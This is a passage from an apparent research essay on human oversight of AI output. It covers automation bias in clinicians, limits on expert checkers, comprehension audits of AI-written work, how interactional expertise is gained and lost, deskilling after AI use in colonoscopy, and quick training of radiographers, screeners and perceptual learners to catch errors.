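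Most of these comparisons cannot show whether someone would have got a particular case right without the advice. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led experts to change a correct judgement. This is much less alarming than the mammography figures, perhaps because the experts had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. But an overseer who answers first has to do the whole task, which removes most of the saving from using a model.

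Training in AI does not fully protect practitioners from model errors either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the training may have reduced the harm, but it did not remove it. This matters for employers who read the EU AI Act's requirement for competent overseers as mainly a requirement for AI literacy.

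The name "automation bias" may also suggest too specific a cause. In 2021 Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave advice about chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine doctors, and said it came from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both groups less accurate, regardless of its stated source. People seem to find it hard to ignore a plausible answer once they have read it. If so, teaching experts to be suspicious of machines won't solve the problem, and an organisation may do better to change when its experts see the machine's answer.

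### Narrow specialties

A practitioner is usually an expert in only a small part of what a model will answer questions about. To check the material in FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues used ten clinicians for the medical exam questions, 20 scientists, six lawyers, two experienced speakers of Lojban and many programmers. Each of the five models attempted all of it. Some of the scientists said they lacked the expertise for a problem in what was nominally their own field, so the researchers had to find someone else.

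Most of the ten clinicians practised in Britain, but the exam questions assumed American practice. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers could not tell whether the clinicians had made a mistake, the official answer was wrong, or doctors in the two countries would treat the patient differently. Among the nine clinicians who shared the questions, two of the most junior tied for the second-best agreement with the official answers. One was still finishing British training, and the other was a surgical resident who had passed the American exams. Recent study of the right material apparently helped at least as much as seniority.

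Experts can disagree even in a tiny field. The second Lojban reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 Lojban questions, arguing that neither answer was grammatical. The first reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether the rule in question matters. An organisation with only one of these reviewers would not have learned of the dispute.

An organisation can send each output to the right specialist, but choosing that specialist also takes expertise. Practitioners are better placed than laypeople to recognise when a problem falls outside their specialty, as the scientists who declined problems did, but they may still fail to notice.

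### A shrinking advantage

As models learn more of what practitioners know, practitioners have less to add. Recchia and colleagues picked most of the medical questions because GPT-4 had got them wrong, but within about a year nearly every model they tested judged the answers better than a practising clinician did.

By the earlier condition for beating deference, an overseer with hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f* helps only while the model's accuracy *p* satisfies

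*p* < *h*/(*h* + *f*).

With the rates from FindTheFlaws, the single clinician's checking would do more harm than good once a model was right about 85% of the time. The limit is about 91% for the surgical panel, 96% for the lawyer and 99% for the Lojban expert and the programmers. The calculation counts missed errors and false alarms as equally bad. Surgeons would probably accept many false alarms to prevent one dangerous error, so they might reasonably keep checking a model that was right well over 91% of the time.

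The limits are lower if a better model's remaining errors are harder to find. If the surgical panel found only half of those errors and still rejected 9% of sound sentences, its limit would fall to about 85%.

As models become more accurate, experts can stay useful for longer by rejecting fewer of the models' outputs. The lawyer in FindTheFlaws found fewer flaws than the surgical panel but raised fewer than half as many false alarms, and so was still useful with a more accurate model. A practitioner who objects only when very confident, as the safety researchers did in their most reliable judgements, could also improve on a model that is more accurate than they are.

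Practitioners' advantage should last longest where models learn little from written sources. Judging the safety proposals in TASTE may be an example, since researchers rarely publish their reasons for thinking a project isn't worth doing. But when experts agree only about half the time, there may be little shared knowledge to learn.

### When experts cannot read everything

Practitioners can catch an error only if they look at the work that contains it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general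 request while a person supervised and approved the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Comments are a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read good code carefully and have nothing to say. Still, the trend is what one would expect if people were approving more code than they could read.

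Their proposed remedy is to test whether people understand the work they have approved. Independent auditors pick a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however much of it an AI system did. After studying the contribution, the auditors question the people responsible, who may not use AI to answer. The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defense.

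The audit does not demand the same depth for everything:

| Aspect of the work | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Architecture and design, how the implementation behaves, and the process that produced it | Thorough |
| Key findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
| The internal workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour | No more than is usual in the industry |

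At least one of the people responsible must understand each key aspect, but no one has to understand them all. If the group fails, it must stop work on the contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the failure. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditing only a sample takes less work than auditing everything, and it works well against bad habits. If nobody on a team understands 20 of its 100 contributions, auditors who check ten at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 20. If there is only one such contribution, the chance is 10%. Auditors could improve on this by concentrating on important work, but they would probably still miss a single mistake or act of sabotage in a minor change.

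Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers check more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In their 1998 account of the experiment with professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt responsible made fewer errors, but that accountability imposed from outside did not significantly predict errors. Audits might therefore change how carefully researchers check only if the researchers come to see understanding the work as part of their job.

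Another weakness of the audit as a safeguard against errors is that it tests whether people can explain the work. An engineer who directed a team of AI agents might prepare by learning a model's explanation of the code, and then answer every question fluently. The engineer would understand the design, which is valuable, but would also repeat any mistake in the explanation. The auditors might notice the mistake when they study the contribution, if they are practitioners and have time to read it.

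## How interactional expertise is acquired and lost

Practitioners rarely have time to check everything a model produces, so an organisation may want help from people who understand a field without practising in it. Such people are scarce because interactional expertise takes a long time to acquire through conversation with practitioners, and it fades when those conversations stop.

### From first conversations to objections

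Collins and Evans (2016) say in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that there must be stages between a novice's halting talk and an expert's fluency, but they do not list them. Collins's own history suggests a rough order.

Collins started with interviews about gravitational waves, conducting eight at laboratories in Britain and America in 1972 and 14 more in 1975 and 1976. An interviewer can collect answers without being able to join a discussion, but in the mid-1990s Collins began to talk physics with the physicists over coffee, lunch and dinner at their conferences. For about ten years he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists.

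Newcomers need practitioners who are willing to talk to them. Visiting detectors helped Collins partly by giving him small talk, such as how beautiful the sunset over Rattlesnake Mountain looked from LIGO's site at Hanford, Washington. But Collins expects practitioners to exclude newcomers who stay for a long time without starting to learn.

Newcomers talk clumsily with experts at first, and the experts' corrections teach them more than vocabulary. For example, a journalist new to cardiology might ask whether a drug works, and a cardiologist might ask whether she means that it lowers cholesterol or prevents heart attacks. The journalist learns that these are different and that cardiologists care more about the second. She may later doubt a model's answer that recommends a drug only because it lowers cholesterol.

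After many such corrections she can follow two cardiologists arguing about a trial, and eventually guess what one of them will say next. Collins tested this kind of anticipation when he challenged his readers to answer Barry Barish's "killer" point about noise. The ability to raise an objection that a practitioner has to answer probably comes last.

Even then, an outsider can overreach. Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, which led to another heated argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

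### How long it takes

The lengths of contact that Collins and Evans mention range from a year or two to a lifetime:

| Length of contact | Example |
|---|---|
| A lifetime, and deep | Blind people among sighted people |
| A lifetime, but less deep | Men and women in liberal societies |
| A good part of a life | People with a chronic illness |
| About ten years, fairly intense | Collins among gravitational-wave physicists |
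| One or two years | An ordinary field study |

These figures are how long some people spent, and Collins and Evans do not claim that any of them is a minimum. Collins probably needed less than ten years. He could talk fluently with physicists by the late 1990s, only a few years after his intense contact with them began, but he did not play the imitation game until about 2005, so we can't tell how much earlier he might have passed. However, he had known the field's controversies since 1972, which must have given him a head start.

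One success is also weak evidence of how often people succeed. In tests by Arsal and colleagues, mobility specialists showed no clear advantage from their years of contact with blind people.

Years are a poor measure of how much someone has talked with practitioners. If Collins went to six meetings a year and talked for six hours a day over five days at each, he had 180 hours of conversation a year, or 1,800 in ten years. A hospital administrator who talked with cardiologists for an hour a day, 220 days a year, would reach that total in just over eight years. One who talked with them for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, would need 40 years. An employer would learn more by asking candidates how often they talked with practitioners, and about what, than by asking how many years they worked in the same place.

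### Whether talk is enough

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who took his doctorate under Collins and Evans and later worked with Hubert Dreyfus, thinks that talk alone is not enough. His *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise* (2013) offers a framework partly for improving training programmes. In 2016 he and F. P. A. Lima used his classification of immersion to criticise the idea of interactional expertise. They distinguished between only talking about the work, talking about it and seeing it, and doing it, and argued that the type of immersion determines what a person can understand.

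Their evidence included examples and quotations from people in training. According to Collins and Evans, trainees found it helpful to visit their future workplaces, and translators felt that getting close to the work helped them learn its language. The parts of the programmes with more restricted contact did not produce high levels of interactional expertise.

Collins and Evans reply that seeing and doing speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. They would expect anyone learning a field's language to take every chance to watch its practitioners, and even to join in. But the trainees were preparing to do a job, so nobody had tested how much they could have learned from a longer period of talk.

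The reply is fair on this evidence, because trainees on site both hear more talk and see more work. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give two groups the same hours of conversation and let only one group watch the work.

Ribeiro and Lima also made a stronger objection, that nobody had produced an example of someone who gained interactional expertise through talk alone. Collins himself had visited all the detectors. He and Evans question how much he could have learned from looking at them. A visitor to a LIGO site sees miles of concrete covers, some steel tubes and a control room full of screens, and Collins doesn't understand most of what the screens display.

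Collins and Evans add the case of Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, a $270 million neutrino detector in a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. Halzen had never been to the Pole. He had often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers were building the components, but he told Collins that he went to talk to the engineers, not to be close to the apparatus. They admit that the anecdote is not decisive, and Halzen, as a physicist, did not start as an outsider.

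Being near the equipment clearly mattered only once, in Tokyo, at an interferometer called TAMA that had unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed light scattering off the inside of the tube that carries the laser beam. Collins's host said this was wrong, because people could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Collins later repeated the argument to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who had believed the scattering explanation, and Sanders changed his mind.

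Sanders had not shaken the tube, and Collins can't remember whether he himself had. Collins and Evans conclude that hearing about the test was as good as performing it. That seems right for a fact that can be stated in a sentence. But Sanders already knew enough about detectors to see why the test was decisive, and the story does not show that someone could acquire all that background by listening.

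Ribeiro and Lima criticise the imitation game because its result depends on the judge as well as the pretender. Colour-blind judges know that many people wrongly think colour-blind people read traffic lights by position, and can use this mistake to catch a pretender. Judges with normal colour vision seldom know what colour-blind people get wrong about people with normal vision, so they may ask easier questions. Collins and Evans accept that judges matter, but reply that a pretender still has to give plausible answers. An organisation that used the game to choose overseers would need judges who know the mistakes outsiders typically make.

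Whether interactional experts need to see the work matters less for oversight than whether they need to do it. An employer who can arrange conversations with cardiologists can usually arrange for someone to watch them work, but doing the work requires years of training and a licence. If Ribeiro and Lima are right that full understanding requires doing the work, interactional experts will always miss some errors that practitioners would catch, but the data on trainees don't show which errors or how many.

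### The argument about bodies

This dispute grew out of the older one about whether understanding depends on the body. Oliver Sacks had described Madeleine, an almost totally disabled woman, as fluent. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger did not accept that she had learned everything from conversation. They argued that she still had a body with a front and a back, and could build on her experience of it. *On interactional expertise*, which Selinger wrote with John Mix, also argues that Collins misunderstands embodiment.

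Ribeiro and Lima added that other people fed Madeleine, washed her and carried her around. She could feel hungry, sad or loved, ask for water, thank people who were kind and complain about a bad day. On this view, she knew what many words meant because she had lived through what they describe.

Collins and Evans accept the description for the sake of argument and ask how Madeleine came to understand other people's lives, which included much she had never done. If she could extrapolate that far from her own limited experience, they see no reason she could not have learned gravitational-wave physics by talking to enough physicists.

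Collins and Evans's reply shows that the case does not refute them, but the case is weak evidence in their favour. Hunger and kindness are part of everyone's life, unlike noise in an interferometer, so success in talking about them does not guarantee success with technical subjects. Sacks was also writing mainly about how Madeleine learned to use her hands at the age of 60, and Collins and Evans concede that this different purpose makes him an unreliable source on their question.

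They put more weight on their experiment with blind people who pretended to be sighted. One sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind participant answered that tennis players are often badly placed to see, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre. This was a good answer, and the participant is very unlikely to have learned it by watching tennis.

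However, the blind players in that experiment had lost their sight early in life. Nearly all the blind speakers in Arsal and colleagues' experiment were blind from birth, and sighted judges did detect them. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the results are compatible with the idea that even a little early experience of seeing helps.

The argument about bodies has limited importance for oversight. Almost any candidate for an overseer's job has had far more physical experience than Madeleine, so her case cannot show whether the candidate also needs to have practised cardiology.

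### Reading, courses and language models

Contact with practitioners is slow and hard to arrange, so a substitute would be valuable. Collins's 2015 marking test provides a little evidence about whether reading and lectures could serve. The most successful of the three astronomers told Collins that their answers were based on seminars by gravitational-wave researchers, papers read for peer-review and policy committees, and semi-popular articles. Their own work in experimental astronomy had helped with the questions about noise.

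Even so, the specialists marked the astronomers only slightly above the social scientists and well below Collins. But only three astronomers took part, and they had picked up the subject in passing. Someone who studied it systematically might have done better.

Courses differ in how much contact they provide. According to Collins, students gain the least tacit knowledge from distance learning, more from an ordinary face-to-face degree, and the most from a doctorate. A doctorate succeeds partly because it immerses the student in a research group's daily conversation.

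Conversation with a language model has an advantage over reading, because a learner can ask half-formed questions at any hour and get corrections. The journalist could ask a model whether a drug works, and a good one would draw the cardiologist's distinction between lowering cholesterol and preventing heart attacks. For settled knowledge like this, a model could plausibly shorten the clumsy early stage and leave practitioners more time for questions only they can answer.

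Reading is less likely to teach the learner whom practitioners trust, because they rarely write this down. In 2015 Collins found that Joe Weber's discredited 1996 paper still passed the screening software used by arXiv, the website where physicists post their papers. That software was much cruder than a current model, which may also have learned from Collins's own accounts of the paper. But if nobody has written that practitioners ignore a paper, a model can't have learned this from reading, and it may still answer confidently about the paper.

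Another problem arises if the learner will later oversee the same model, or one trained on similar text. A person who learned cardiology from a model may have learned its mistakes too, and would then see them as correct. Their approval would be weak evidence that the model is right, like that of the followers in Goldman's example. Learners could reduce the risk by asking a practitioner about the points on which the model seems most certain, but this requires access to practitioners.

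Researchers could test whether a model can substitute for practitioners by giving some learners 100 hours of conversation with practitioners and others 100 hours with a model, then asking both groups to mark the same flawed answers. If Collins is right, the group that talked with practitioners should be better at spotting omissions and judging credibility, but might do no better on textbook facts.

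### Collins's mistake about gravity gradients

Collins's own interactional expertise began to fade after the mid-2000s, when he saw less of the physicists. Writing two more books about them revived it somewhat, but by 2015 it had faded again.

One question in the 2015 test was which sources of noise the designers of the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, would reduce by building it underground and cooling it. Part of the answer is gravity gradients, which are changes in the gravitational pull on the mirrors as matter moves nearby. Collins thought the main cause was wind, which changes the density of the air, and that a shallow tunnel would avoid the problem.

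That had been the right answer ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that the effect of the air was small and that tiny seismic ripples in the Earth's surface mattered more. Escaping those ripples would require a much deeper tunnel.

When Collins marked the physicists' answers, he mistakenly believed they were wrong, and he discovered his error only after many inquiries. He estimates that his outdated knowledge lowered their average mark by about two points, from 25 to 23. An overseer who made the same mistake would raise false alarms with complete confidence.

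Collins's own answers gave little sign that he had lost expertise. The specialists marked them almost as high as the gravitational-wave physicists' answers, and he thinks this result understates how much he had lost. An employer who tested overseers only on how well they discuss a field could therefore miss such a decline. Asking them to mark answers that reflect recent changes in the field would be more likely to reveal it.

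Collins could have corrected this mistake by reading. A 2011 review article identified seismic surface waves as the dominant source of gravity gradients, and today a language model could probably tell him the same. But he did not know that anything had changed, so he had no reason to check. People who talk regularly with practitioners hear about such changes without asking. An overseer who lacks that contact would be sensible to look up a recent review before rejecting an answer.

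He found it much harder to recover his knowledge of whom to trust. In September 2015, when LIGO made its first detection, he saved 104 of the physicists' emails from the first Monday and Tuesday. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

This changed what Collins could learn from the emails. He told one scientist that he found a certain argument very weird. The scientist agreed, but joked that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the person, so he could not have worked this out himself. He could fill technical gaps with a few emails or phone calls, but he says that learning the competence and biases of a whole community "takes years".

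Collins's experience alone cannot establish how quickly interactional expertise decays, and the rate presumably depends on how fast a field changes and how often people join it. But if his case is typical, an organisation cannot assume that someone hired with the right background will stay useful. The ability to judge disputed claims, which is the best reason to hire an interactional expert, would also take the longest to rebuild.

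Practitioners' knowledge goes out of date too. Collins and Evans cite Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, two distinguished scientists whose views on AIDS contributed to Thabo Mbeki's decision about AZT. Their distinction did not make them good judges of what HIV specialists had since learned.

### Skill loss among people who use AI

An overseer may also lose skill because AI has taken over the work that kept them in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, asks when a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts would lose the feel for a strategic omission. It argues that better AI can therefore weaken oversight. The argument is plausible, but testing it requires measuring what people can do unaided before and after they start using AI.

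Some of the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer.

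| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| About three months afterwards | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| About three months afterwards | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 184 of the 648 patients, but they found them in 145. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

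The result also matters for studies of whether AI helps. Someone who compared only the two later groups would credit the AI with a gain of 2.9 points, although the doctors had found growths at least as often before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI for this reason.

Other changes could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates were partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may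 lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less actively after getting used to software that marks suspicious spots. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, since three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. A habit of searching less could be just as dangerous for patients as lost knowledge, but it might be easier to reverse.

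In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", since doctors who let AI spot polyps might pay more attention to examining hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this reallocation becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

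Okumura and colleagues reached a more reassuring result after following endoscopists at a single centre for three years and analysing more than 4,700 matched examinations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, reports that they found no decline in performance when the endoscopists worked without AI. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others neither improved significantly nor got worse.

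That is nearly the opposite of the Polish pattern, where the centres with the highest starting rates lost the most. The editorial points out that the team included developers of the AI system, and that the study covered only one centre and no beginners. But it wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, since all 19 were experienced. Neither study randomly assigned doctors to start using AI or carry on without it, so a hospital has to measure its own doctors' skills rather than assume they will last or fade.

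The doctors in these studies were practitioners. Interactional experts have no practical skill to lose, but they depend on the skill of practitioners. Collins and Evans hold that a field's language develops only while its members keep using it and doing the work. If programmers stop reading code and doctors stop searching for adenomas unaided, outsiders may have less to learn from talking to them. Practitioners who take their questions to a model might also talk less to one another, leaving outsiders fewer conversations to join. An organisation that relies on interactional experts therefore has a reason to keep some practitioners working without AI.

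## Whether error-catching can be trained faster than full expertise

An organisation that is short of practitioners may want to train overseers quickly. It could try to give people interactional expertise in less time than the years Collins spent among physicists. It could teach a narrow skill, such as noticing wrong doses, without teaching the rest of medicine. Or it could improve people's calibration, so that they know when to accept a model's answer and when to check it or pass it on. The evidence is strongest for teaching narrow skills, because hospitals have done it for decades.

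### Radiographers who report X-rays

Radiographers take X-rays, and radiologists, who are doctors, traditionally interpret them. In the UK many radiographers now do both. *Radiographer reporting* (Culpan, Culpan and colleagues, 2019) traces the change to "red dot" schemes, first described in 1985, in which radiographers marked images that looked abnormal. Since the 1990s some radiographers have written the final report. By 2017 radiographers and sonographers were writing an estimated 35% of the UK's imaging reports.

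The usual course that trains radiographers to write reports takes 9 to 12 months, while a radiologist needs at least five years of specialist training after becoming a doctor. For X-rays of bones and joints, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for the education and training of reporting practitioners* (2022) require trainee radiographers to write at least 1,000 practice reports and get feedback on them. They must also score 90% in an exam of 100 cases.

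This comparison makes the training look faster than it is, because the trainees are already qualified radiographers and the early courses recruited people with substantial clinical experience. Many had presumably spent years discussing images with radiologists, so they may have had considerable interactional expertise before the course began.

Several studies have measured how accurately radiographers read images. Loughran (1994) reported on three radiographers who had taken weekly tutorials for six months. *Accuracy of radiographer plain radiograph reporting in clinical practice* (Brealey, Hahn and colleagues, 2005) pooled 12 studies, including Loughran's. *Accuracy of Radiographers red dot* (Brealey, Scally and Hahn, 2006) looked at the simpler job of marking abnormal images. *Towards task shifting?* compared experienced radiographers with junior doctors at an African hospital. In the table,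 a hit is an abnormal image that the reader identifies, and a false alarm is a normal image that the reader calls abnormal.

| Readers | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran's three radiographers, after training | 95.9% | 3.4% |
| Radiologists at the same hospital | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| Reporting radiographers, 12 studies pooled | 92.6% | 2.3% |
| Radiographers marking bone X-rays, untrained | 71% | 4% |
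| Radiographers marking bone X-rays, trained | 81% | 5% |
| Experienced radiographers, African hospital | 86.3% | 35.0% |
| Junior doctors, African hospital | 68.7% | 34.5% |

Loughran's trainees found almost as many fractures as the radiologists did, but in 1,000 normal X-rays they would have reported about 34 nonexistent fractures, compared with about 4 for the radiologists. If the same pattern holds for AI oversight, a short course could produce people who catch most errors but raise too many false alarms to improve on an accurate model. Better training may close the gap. Brealey and colleagues found no evidence of a difference between trained radiographers and radiologists on emergency X-rays, and that training made radiographers more accurate on normal images.

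The African result suggests that long familiarity with images can help more than a general medical education, since the junior doctors had medical degrees but less than three years of experience after registering.

Chest X-rays are harder, but radiographers with postgraduate training have done well on those too. *The Diagnostic Accuracy of Reporting Radiographer Chest X-ray Interpretations* (Woznitza, 2016) compared them with consultant radiologists using the area under the curve, which is roughly the probability that a reader finds a random abnormal image more suspicious than a random normal one. The radiographers scored 0.909 and the consultants 0.903. In a second experiment, doctors diagnosed 66% of cases correctly with the radiographers' reports and 59% with the consultants' reports, but the difference was not statistically significant.

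Hospitals limit what each radiographer may report, often to certain parts of the body, which makes sense because skill varies by body part. When radiographers sorted emergency X-rays into normal and abnormal, they caught 90% of abnormalities in bones but 78% in chests and abdomens. The Royal College of Radiologists also requires trainees to recognise the limits of their practice and know when to consult a specialist, so the course teaches some calibration along with the narrow skill.

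The exam tests that calibration only roughly. About 70 of its 100 cases are abnormal, which leaves 30 normal ones. A candidate who wrongly flags 5% of normal X-rays has a probability of

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

of flagging none of the 30. An exam for AI overseers would need many more sound outputs, because an accurate model leaves very little room for false alarms.

### Screeners who read cell samples

Cervical screening programmes let some staff clear samples without letting them diagnose abnormalities. In England the laboratory first tests each sample for high-risk types of HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. If the test is positive, a screener examines the cells under a microscope. The government's guidance, *Cervical screening* (2025), allows a competent screener to report that the cells are normal, but only a cytopathologist (a doctor who specialises in cells) or a consultant biomedical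 scientist may report that they are abnormal.

Cervical cytology screeners don't need a degree. The Scottish Cytology Training School accepts trainees with four GCSEs, the exams pupils usually take at 16. The introductory course described on NEPSEC's *NHSCSP Approved Cytology Training Centre* page lasts 120 hours, about 80 of them at the microscope. According to Input Youth's careers page *Cervical Cytology Screener*, trainees then need at least two years of on-the-job training to qualify.

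The right to report abnormal cells takes far longer to earn than the right to report that nothing is wrong, which takes two years. The Institute of Biomedical Science's *ASD Cervical Cytology* (2018) requires biomedical scientists to have at least seven years' experience after registration before they can start the diploma for reporting abnormal cells.

American test results can be used to compare screeners with doctors. Pathologists and cytotechnologists (the American equivalent of screeners) must pass a test in which they read ten slides in two hours. The *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* give the share who failed at the first attempt, and *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (2011) covers 37,029 tests over the next four years.

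| Who took the test | Failed in 2005 | Failed in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 7% | 3.4% |
| Pathologists who work with cytotechnologists | 10% | 4.2% |
| Pathologists who screen slides alone | 33% | 13.7% |

The cytotechnologists, who had the shorter training, did best. But examiners mark pathologists more strictly, and more of the pathologists who screen alone would have passed under the cytotechnologists' rules. About three-quarters of the cytotechnologists' failures were automatic, meaning the candidate had called a slide with a serious lesion normal, while 64% of the errors by pathologists who screen alone were false positives.

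The English division of roles protects patients well against screeners' false alarms, because a more senior person looks at every suspicious slide. It protects them less directly against misses, because nobody more senior has to look at a slide the screener calls normal. The programme therefore retests patients who have HPV and apparently normal cells after 12 months, and if the virus is still there after 24 months, it sends them for a closer examination however their cells look. Cervical cancer usually takes at least ten years to develop, which leaves time for retesting. An organisation that copied this division of roles for AI output would need its own way to find errors the first checker missed, and it might have much less time.

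### Learning from many corrected examples

Radiographers and screeners spend much of their training looking at cases and finding out whether they judged them correctly. Perceptual training consists only of this activity. Learners judge hundreds of images and get the correct answer immediately after each one, without learning any rules.

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, trained about 140 people, mostly students, who knew nothing about X-rays, to spot hip fractures. Each image showed one hip, and half of the images showed a fracture. If a learner made a mistake, the image appeared again with arrows pointing to any fracture. Before training, learners were right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards they took a test on new images.

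The best learners did remarkably well. Chen and colleagues estimated that the top five in a group of about 25 would match first- and second-year radiology residents after 1,037 images, and qualified radiologists after 1,121. Learners spent an average of 2.77 seconds on each image, and

1,121 × 2.77 seconds ≈ 52 minutes,

which is the training time that the study reports. It apparently leaves out the time spent on feedback. The average learner never reached even the residents' level, after as many as 1,280 images over two days.

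Chen and colleagues picked the top five using the first half of the final test and measured their accuracy on the second half, so lucky guesses in the first half did not inflate the result. The comparison still favours the students, because only five radiologists took part and the researchers had removed images showing tumours or metal implants, which a radiologist in a hospital also has to notice.

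Learners who saw only difficult images, 62 shown four times each, did worse than learners who saw 200 images of mixed difficulty. Repetition was probably not the cause, since in another comparison showing 320 images twice worked as well as showing 640 once. Novices seem to need easy cases to learn what they are looking for. Because repetition does little harm, a course that has few examples with reliable answers can reuse them.

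Lung tumours are much harder to learn. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (2020), Sha, Toh and colleagues gave novices 180 trials a day for four days. The novices started at chance and improved, even on images they had never seen, but remained far from perfect. The improvement largely disappeared when they saw only the tumour or only the rest of the lung, so they had evidently learned how a tumour looks against its surroundings.

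Training can also reduce false alarms. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices judged 100 skin images with immediate feedback and afterwards raised 19% fewer false alarms about melanoma.

These methods should also work for AI output that looks similar from case to case, such as a program's outlines of tumours on scans. They seem less promising for text. Fractures look much the same in most patients, but a checker can't tell a wrong dose from a correct one by appearance and has to compare it with another source. Practice could teach a checker which sentences to look up, which is less than Chen's students learned but still useful.

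Training sets also contain far more errors than real work does. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A checker who trains on a set where half the answers are wrong, and then oversees a model that errs 1% of the time, may similarly miss a larger share of the errors.

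### Accelerated expertise

In their 2014 book *Accelerated Expertise*, Robert Hoffman and colleagues ask a more ambitious question: how to bring people to high proficiency in less than the usual decade. Much of that decade is spent on routine work, and the most instructive cases are rare. They therefore recommend collecting difficult cases from experienced people and turning them into exercises, so that trainees see within months cases that would otherwise take years to come up.

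A well-known success is Sherlock, a computer tutor that Alan Lesgold and colleagues built for US Air Force technicians who repaired complicated electronic test equipment. It simulated faults and coached trainees as they looked for them. After 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock, trainees found faults about as well as technicians with four more years on the job.

That result is impressive, but it came from specific conditions. The technicians already had basic training, they could check in the simulator whether they had found the fault, and the test covered the same equipment they had trained on. The emphasis on difficult cases may also suit people with basic training better than beginners, given what happened to Chen's students when they saw only difficult images.

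Sherlock taught contributory expertise, but an overseer may need the kind of judgement that people pick up in conversation. ShadowBox, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein's group, comes closer to teaching that. Trainees read about a difficult situation and rank the possible actions, then see how a panel of experts ranked them and why. To adapt it for AI oversight, an organisation could have trainees rank five heart trials by how much weight a model's answer should give them, then read several cardiologists' rankings and reasons.

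Such exercises would record some of what newcomers usually learn in informal conversation, and might shorten the early stages of immersion by years. They would also go out of date. Collins's views on gravity gradients were wrong within ten years, and a library of cardiologists' opinions would need regular revision by people who still talk to cardiologists. Nobody has shown that ShadowBox or any other course produces interactional expertise, so claims of a shortcut are speculative.

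### Training people to catch AI errors

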